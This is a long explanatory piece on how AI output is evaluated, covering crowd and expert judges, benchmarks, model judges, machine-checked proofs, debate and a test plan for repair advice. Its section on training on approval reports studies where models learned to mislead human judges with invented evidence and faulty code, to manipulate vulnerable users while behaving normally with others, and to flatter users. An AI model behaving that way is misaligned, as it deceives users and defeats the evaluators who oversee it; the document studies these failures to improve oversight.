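Stories have no original text for a judge to compare them with. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked crowd workers and English teachers to rate short stories by people and by GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Both groups rated grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and how much they liked the story. The teachers' ratings distinguished human stories from generated ones, but the crowd workers' ratings did not, even though the researchers had accepted only workers with good records.

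The crowd workers did better when they saw a human story and a generated one together. They apparently struggled partly because they had no standard to compare a story with, while teachers have read many stories. But the lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study of literary prose also saw passages in pairs, and they still disagreed with the trained writers.

These results were a problem for research on open-ended text generation. Karpinska and colleagues looked at 45 papers in the field and found that most left out important details of how they had used crowd workers. Readers of those papers can't tell whether a reported improvement would still appear with better judges.

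### Training a model on approval

Judges also influence how models answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers. The developer trains a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. If the judges can't see an error, this training doesn't reward the model for correcting it.

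Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The judges approve all the right answers and half of the 40 wrong ones, which makes 80 approvals. If training turns ten wrong answers into right ones, approvals rise to 85. If training instead makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that judges approve three quarters of them, approvals rise to 90 and the model still gets only 60 right. Training on approval would favour the second change.

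Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used programming problems and questions about long passages, both with known answers. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their decisions on answers from the models before and after this kind of training.

After training, the models convinced people more often but did not solve the tasks better. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programming problems. The trained models became better at defending wrong answers, for example by inventing evidence or citing the passage selectively. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried, and their code was harder to read.

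The models were small and the judges had little time, so these figures don't predict what would happen with a current model and a patient specialist. Later work supports the general mechanism. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models could learn to recognize and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so a test that sampled ordinary users would probably have missed the manipulation.

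In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, then withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which may have weakened other signals that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its automatic tests looked good and the users who had tried the update seemed to like it.

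Developers can avoid relying on approval when a program can check the answer, as it can for many mathematics and programming problems. But a check can also miss problems, as Chen and colleagues found when they rewarded a model only for producing valid CAD solids.

### Professionals comparing finished work

OpenAI has since built one of the largest tests that use expert judges. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including accounting, nursing and engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other people from the same occupation received the request and its accompanying files, then ranked unlabelled results from models and a professional. Comparisons took more than an hour on average.

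At launch in autumn 2025, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The judges rated its work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name, so some judges may have guessed which results came from a model.

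Appearance also matters to experts. Claude won overall and did best on layout and formatting, although GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. For example, more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its files carefully and inspect them as images, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Good formatting matters in professional work, but a model could improve its score by fixing its formatting without getting any more facts right.

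Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. When other professionals reviewed GPT-5 results that had lost to human work, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. They considered about 29 percent bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent that could do serious harm, such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23 percent of cases, they preferred the model's work.

Expert judgement also takes up much of the time that a model saves. A professional needed 404 minutes for an average task, while GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, making it about 90 times as fast. But someone has to review the result, which took 109 minutes, and GPT-5 won only 39 percent of the time. If the professional redoes the task in the other 61 percent of cases, the average time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as the professional doing every task alone.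 The estimate is somewhat pessimistic because many losing results were usable or needed only a correction. It also leaves out the consequences of a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

A newer model can do worse at this kind of work. On an adaptation of GDPval by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The points work like chess ratings, so judges should prefer the older model's work about 56 percent of the time. Astra may have stopped working too early, since it averaged 24 steps per task compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

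### Work that a client would accept

Models score far lower on the Remote Labor Index, the test based on real freelance projects. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has the best rate on the Center for AI Safety's results page at 15.8 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 percent and GPT-5.5 at 6.3 percent. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the others could spend up to $50, because it costs more to run. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

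| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Stricter judges are unlikely to be the main reason for this gap. In the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators, who are trained workers and subject experts, vote on each project. According to Mazeika and colleagues, an evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, much less than in GDPval. Evaluators in a hurry would probably miss faults, which would make the scores too high. The evaluators know which work is the professional's, so a bias against AI could lower the scores, but even an unbiased evaluator would reject a file that won't open.

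The standard for success doesn't explain the gap either. GDPval's scores would rise if it counted every usable result as a success, because many of the losing results were usable.

The projects differ more. Most GDPval results are documents, spreadsheets and slides, while the Remote Labor Index includes many 3D models, animations and architectural designs. In roughly 400 evaluations of the first models, 35.7 percent of the results were incomplete and 17.6 percent had corrupted or unusable files. Evaluators also judged 45.6 percent to be of poor quality and found inconsistencies in 14.8 percent, such as a house that changed its appearance from one picture to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound, images, writing and data. For example, models could separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment or make sound effects for a retro video game.

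The freelance projects also took people longer, an average of 28.9 hours compared with about seven for GDPval. But the Center for AI Safety found that success rates in the Remote Labor Index did not fall as human working time rose. A model may finish digital art that takes a person hours, yet fail to transcribe music that a skilled musician could write down quickly.

One project was to redesign an engagement ring with a different cut of stone and produce both a CAD model and realistic pictures. Fable 5's ring was much better than those by earlier models, but the evaluators still considered it unprofessional. The prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, had a crude rounded design that a jeweller would notice but a customer looking at the picture might not.

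Brand and Burnham point out that both tests probably overstate how well a model would do in an ordinary job, where tasks are less self-contained. Patwardhan and colleagues found some evidence for this when they cut the instructions to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out what the task required.

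### Advice for European companies

In *EuroExec*, published in August 2026, 47 experts with business and management experience judged written advice on cases such as a restructuring that needs the agreement of a German works council. Two experts scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities and checked it against 5 to 10 requirements. An answer counted as solving the task if its scores averaged at least 3 and it met at least 60 percent of the requirements.

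| Source of the answer | Tasks solved | Average score | Checklist met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (33 tasks) | 92.4% | 4.33 | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.9% | 4.14 | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.3% | 3.91 | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.1% | 3.78 | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.9% | 3.64 | 47.5% |

*EuroExec* concludes that all the models fall short of the professional standard, but the table supports this less clearly than it seems to. Fable 5's average score was close to the experts', and most of the gap came from the checklists. The experts who wrote the human answers had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what an answer had to contain. A different expert who saw only the question would probably have met fewer of the requirements.

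The way the questions were chosen also puts the models at a disadvantage. The authors had to rewrite each question or its checklist until a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60 percent of the requirements, which took about 30 attempts on average. The questions are therefore hard for language models and not a typical sample of what managers ask. The models also had no access to files or the internet.

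The blind rankings are better evidence, because the judges only had to choose the answer they preferred. On the 33 tasks with a human answer, they ranked it above all six models 74 percent of the time. They may still have favoured answers that covered the checklist.

The correlation between two experts' scores for the same answer was only 0.29, though it rose to 0.52 for the checklists. Specific requirements seem to help experts agree, as marking specific errors did in translation. The ranking of the models was still stable because it averaged hundreds of answers, and samples of 100 questions were typically enough to separate each model from the next.

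### Can a model replace the expert?

The *EuroExec* evaluations took more than 4,000 hours of expert time, so researchers have a strong reason to use model judges. They usually test a model judge by comparing its agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other.

| Study and measure | Model judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues, share of matching verdicts | 66% | 71% |
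| *InsightPro*, correlation of scores | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| *EuroExec*, rank correlation of preferences | 0.47 | 0.34 |

*InsightPro* used GPT-6 Astra as the judge and had three experts rate research ideas. Weaker judges agreed less with the experts than Astra did, with a correlation of 0.43 for the small model Qwen3.8-27B. *InsightPro* cites Astra's result as support for using that model as a judge.

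A model judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other and still miss much of what they have in common. Each expert's score combines a view the experts share with personal taste and chance. If taste and chance are independent across experts, a judge that captured the shared view perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.75 with one expert, the square root of the experts' 0.57 correlation with each other. Astra's correlation is 0.59, well below that.

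Soundness, the quality on which the experts agreed least, was also the hardest for every model judge. It was the only one on which Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. A second experiment suggests that the level of detail is one reason. When a model wrote up the same ideas in more detail without changing the central proposal, two model judges raised the average soundness score for one set of ideas from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while their scores for contribution hardly changed. Some of the increase may be legitimate, because a fuller text can answer a reader's doubts, but *InsightPro* concludes that the soundness score mainly reflects how detailed the description is.

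In a smaller study, *HypER* (Vasu, Basu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model judge with medical experts on 15 generated hypotheses and found a similar weakness. The model and the experts agreed moderately on clarity and impact but much less on originality and feasibility. Vasu and colleagues suspect that model judges overvalue fluency, though 15 examples are too few to establish this.

In *EuroExec*, the judge DeepSeek v4-Pro put the models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences. It gave the best model 4.54 and the worst 2.72, while the experts gave them 4.14 and 3.04. *EuroExec* attributes the judge's high correlation with the experts to these exaggerated differences, but stretching the scores alone can't change a rank correlation, because the order stays the same. A more likely explanation is that the model judge ranks answers more consistently than any one person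 does.

A judge can also get the ranking right but badly misjudge how much work is acceptable. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens the files in ordinary applications and decides whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted its strictness until it accepted about 3 percent of the work by four earlier models, as human evaluators had, and then tried it on newer models.

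| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the model judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People must have rejected nearly two thirds or more of the GPT-5.5 results that the judge accepted. The Center for AI Safety attributes this to the judge being poor at operating professional software, just like the models it judges. For example, it may have rated GPT-5.5's picture of a bathroom highly without properly inspecting the malformed 3D model behind it. The judge worked well on the earlier models, perhaps because their failures were easier to see.

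Using several model judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used GDPval tasks to compare the value of AI work with the energy it consumes. Its three judges, small models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the same verdict between 72.3 and 77.2 percent of the time. That shows some consistency, but the judges would also agree if they all failed to open a file properly.

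## How can a demo be tested so that non-experts can rely on the result?

Someone who can't tell whether a repair answer is correct can still find out how many answers the model gave, who checked them and how. Publishing those facts takes no expert time, while a blind review by specialists can take hundreds of hours.

### What to publish with a demo

A company that wants outsiders to trust a demo can publish:

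1. the prompts, who chose them, and evidence that nobody changed them after the first run
2. the model's name, version and settings
3. every output, including the bad ones
4. the number of attempts, including abandoned ones
5. any hints, retries or editing by people

This shows how much selection went into a demo, but it doesn't find any faults.

Mathematicians have asked AI companies for most of these details. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) contains recommendations from an independent advisory group, which received over 600 replies to a survey. For each result, the group wants the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also wants any company that releases many results at once to explain how it chose the problems and how many of similar difficulty its model failed to solve.

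In August 2026, OpenAI published "a selection of ten results" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had paid to work on without success. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company consulted an advisory group and this time included statistics about the problems attempted.

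Those statistics let readers calculate a success rate. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI counts 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those it tried. Solving 234 open problems is extraordinary, but a mathematician deciding whether to give the model a new one also needs to know the success rate. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

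### How many clean trials are enough?

If a model makes a serious error in a share *p* of its answers, the chance of seeing no serious error in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher error rate would make that result even less likely. For small *p*, the limit is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

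| Trials without a serious error | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One successful demo rules out almost no error rate. Even 60 trials without a serious error are compatible with a serious error in one answer out of 20. If one of the 60 contains a serious error, the upper limit on the error rate rises to 7.7 percent.

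The trials also have to resemble how people will use the model. Asking about the same stuck camera 60 times mostly measures how the model handles that camera. Sixty questions about different film cameras would still provide little evidence of how it handles microwave ovens, which contain a capacitor that can kill.

The formula only accounts for errors that the judges notice. If they miss half of the serious errors, the serious error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent after 60 trials in which they found none. A lay judge who never notices a missing safety warning could approve thousands of answers without showing that the model is safe.

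### Trying the output

Using a demo's output exposes many of its faults and often takes little expert time, but somebody has to decide what to check. If a tester had followed Gemini's advice to open the camera and take out the film, the lever would probably have moved again. The test would have looked like a success until the tester developed the film and found that light had damaged the photos.

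Bolting a printed plastic plate to the machine it was designed for shows whether any holes are in the wrong place, but not whether the steel version will survive years of vibration. An engineer can power a new circuit board from a supply that limits the current, so that a short circuit is less likely to burn anything. A board that works on the bench may still overheat in its case or interfere with a radio.

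A violinist who plays through a generated part will find any note below the open G string, normally the lowest note on the instrument, but playing the part doesn't settle whether the melody is dull.

Some outputs are too dangerous for an amateur to try without precautions. If a beginner is going to try instructions for discharging a cathode-ray tube, a technician has to read the instructions first and stay in the room, or the tester has to use a tube that is known to be safe.

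### Checking by program

An executable test is a program that measures or searches an output and returns pass or fail. It can check that a plate has four holes 80 mm apart or that a line has ten syllables. Once somebody has written the test, it can repeat the check thousands of times, so experts spend their time on the requirements instead of on each output.

A test can't check a requirement that nobody wrote down. Suppose a test for phone repairs looks for the words "disconnect the battery" before "remove the screen". It will reject a correct answer that says "unplug the power cell" and accept one that uses the right words but describes the wrong connector. It also doesn't account for phones whose screen has to come off before anyone can reach the battery.

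Test writers can close some of these gaps by adding tests that catch deliberately faulty outputs, as Mallis and colleagues did for CAD.

### Why machine-checked proofs are different

In mathematics, a program can check the whole argument. A person or a model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every step must follow from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions or something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, so polished writing doesn't affect the result, and someone who doesn't understand the proof can run the check.

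Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them, and none of the three included Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. A sign error is easy to miss in a long paper, but Lean rejects a step that doesn't follow.

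On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, written with Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note that didn't contain the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how dozens of people rebuilt the proof on their own computers within a day and several independently written checkers accepted it. Two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and the statement, although nobody had yet written out the whole argument for human readers.

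People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a properly written statement, though it would reject any attempt to prove it.

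A statement that is accidentally too easy causes more trouble, because Lean can accept a proof of it. If someone mistyped the conditions so that *n* had to be both above 3 and below 3, Lean would accept a very short proof, since no such number exists. The proof would be correct but would not establish Fermat's theorem.

Some of OpenAI's code proves less than the paper it accompanies. Xena counts about 290 results with Lean code and finds that in around 38 of them the code doesn't state the main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said otherwise, so the mistake would be the reader's if they took "comes with Lean code" to mean that Lean had checked the main result.

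Checking the statement can be quick or very slow. Lean's standard library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that people had written years earlier. But the statement of a recent machine-checked classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. As of November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. Running the check can also be hard. Xena's author needed a borrowed machine with 500 gigabytes of memory to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's theorem.

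Lean can also help a non-expert find a mistake. Fukui, a psychiatrist, had written a long proof about magic squares. A journal reviewer declined to search it for errors but suggested formalising it. Fukui had never used Lean, and AI agents wrote most of the code. Stating the last step formally exposed a claim the manuscript had never proved.

Repair instructions have no equivalent of the kernel. To check them, a program would need a complete description of the device, its fault and everything the owner might do, along with a formal definition of "safe". For most devices, nobody has written any of these.

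### Judging with a model's help

When no program can check an answer, a model might help a non-expert judge it. The model can write a critique that lists possible faults in the answer, or two models can debate, each defending a different answer and attacking the other's. Researchers test both methods on questions whose right answers they know, either from experts or from a text that the non-experts can't read.

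*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at debate that failed. People who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them, but they did improve when given extracts that a person had chosen from the text.

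Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models argued about a story that the human judges couldn't read, and software marked which of their quotations came from it. The judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they saw only the question and possible answers. Some of that gain may come from the verified quotations rather than the debate, as the earlier result with extracts suggests.

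A lay judge of repair advice can see the whole answer but lacks the skill to evaluate it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using weaker models in place of human judges. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When they didn't, as on mathematics questions, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

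In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people also judged factual claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI advisers argued opposite sides than after hearing from a single adviser. Published evidence helps settle such claims, but an adviser can't cite a study to show that the cap on a particular monitor is glued down.

A model that critiques answers can flag faults that don't exist. Suppose ten of 100 repair answers are dangerous, and a model flags eight of them but also flags 18 of the 90 safe ones. A technician can quickly dismiss most of the 26 warnings. A non-expert can only reject all 26 answers, which discards 18 safe ones and still leaves two dangerous ones among the other 74.

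It therefore makes sense to test the helper before relying on it. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a test built from expert reports on 16 AI-written proofs with 24 known errors. Only three of the proofs are correct, so the test can show whether a model finds real errors but gives little idea of how often the model raises false alarms.

Builders can accept a wrong answer even when a model helps them check it. In February 2026 OpenAI had a model attempt ten unpublished research problems set by mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that its researchers had the model exchange messages with ChatGPT, partly to verify the proofs, and that for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts themselves. They initially thought the proof for problem 2 was probably correct, but changed their minds after comments from the people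 who set the problem and from other mathematicians.

### Blind review by experts

The mathematicians behind those problems tightened the rules for their next round, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran four AI systems on ten new problems themselves, gave each system one attempt without human help, and published the solutions, logs and costs. They replaced the systems' names with animal names, and two or three specialists graded each solution on a scale from "essentially flawless" to rejected.

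Checking the 39 solutions took 30 experts, but they found faults that an outsider would probably have missed, because the proofs were long, looked careful and had references. The solutions often covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly. Some claimed that a crucial step followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that didn't contain the result.

The organisers repeated the test in October 2026 and took points away for wrong answers, so leaving a problem blank scored better than answering it wrongly. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. The specialists scored correctness, writing and credit to earlier work separately, and only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. Ten problems are still too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Even if they were a random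 sample of similar problems, nine successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55 to over 99 percent.

### A test plan for repair instructions

Suppose a company says its model writes safe repair instructions. That claim is too broad to test, so the company and an independent organiser first agree on a narrower one: fewer than 1 percent of the model's answers to amateurs about phones, laptops and small kitchen appliances contain a serious error. The numbers in the following plan are examples, which the organiser could change before the test but not afterwards.

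The organiser draws 400 questions at random from repair forums, with no more than one for each type of device. All of them must have been posted after the model's training ended, and some should concern faults that an amateur must not try to repair, such as a swollen battery. The organiser deposits the questions, the prompt and the decision rule with a third party. The model then answers each question once, with the same settings customers get.

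Technicians write answers to another 100 questions for comparison. For 30 more, the model writes the answers. A technician who isn't one of the judges corrects each answer and then plants one serious error in it, such as deleting the step that unplugs the device. An assistant puts all 530 answers into the same plain format, without changing the instructions, and shuffles them.

Two technicians who specialise in the device judge each answer separately. If they disagree about a serious error, a third technician decides. None of them works for the company or knows where an answer came from. They must assume that the reader does exactly what the answer says and nothing else, so that they don't fill in missing steps from experience. At ten minutes per answer, the first two judges need about 177 hours in total.

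The judges mark errors by severity, as professional translators do:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | Could injure someone or destroy something irreplaceable | Running a disk repair program before copying a failing drive |
| Major | The repair fails, or causes damage that someone can fix | Replacing a circuit board when the power cord is broken |
| Minor | Causes confusion or delay but no damage | Calling a screw by the wrong name |

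A missing warning counts the same as a false statement if it could lead to the same harm.

Amateurs then follow 40 of the answers that pass, using donated devices with the same faults. A technician watches and steps in before anyone does something dangerous, and each intervention counts as a serious error. These trials can reveal missing steps that both judges filled in without noticing, but 40 trials without a serious error would not, on their own, rule out a serious error rate of 7.5 percent.

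The model passes if all three of these conditions hold:

1. The judges caught at least 27 of the 30 planted faults. If they caught fewer, the test has no valid result and the organiser needs better judges.
2. Neither the judges nor the trials found a serious error in the 400 answers.
3. At least 80 percent of the 400 answers had no serious or major error. Sending the owner to a repair shop counts as a major error if the job was safe and easy, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing to help.

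If the judges find no serious faults in 400 answers, the upper limit on the serious error rate is 0.75 percent. If they miss one serious fault in ten, the limit rises to 0.83 percent. The small margin below 1 percent is useful because 30 planted faults give only a rough estimate of how many the judges miss.

Counting only the judges' review, a model that makes serious errors in 1 percent of its answers would meet the second condition about 3 percent of the time. But a model that makes them in only 0.1 percent would still fail it about 30 percent of the time. A larger sample that allowed one or two errors would fail fewer good models but take more of the technicians' time. The 100 human answers help set the standard for later tests. If technicians make serious errors in three of them, a 1 percent limit may hold the model to a higher standard than the advice people get now.

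The company also has to report every earlier attempt at the test and use new questions each time. If it tested 20 versions of the model, each with a true serious error rate of 1 percent, there is about a 42 percent chance that at least one would meet the second condition.
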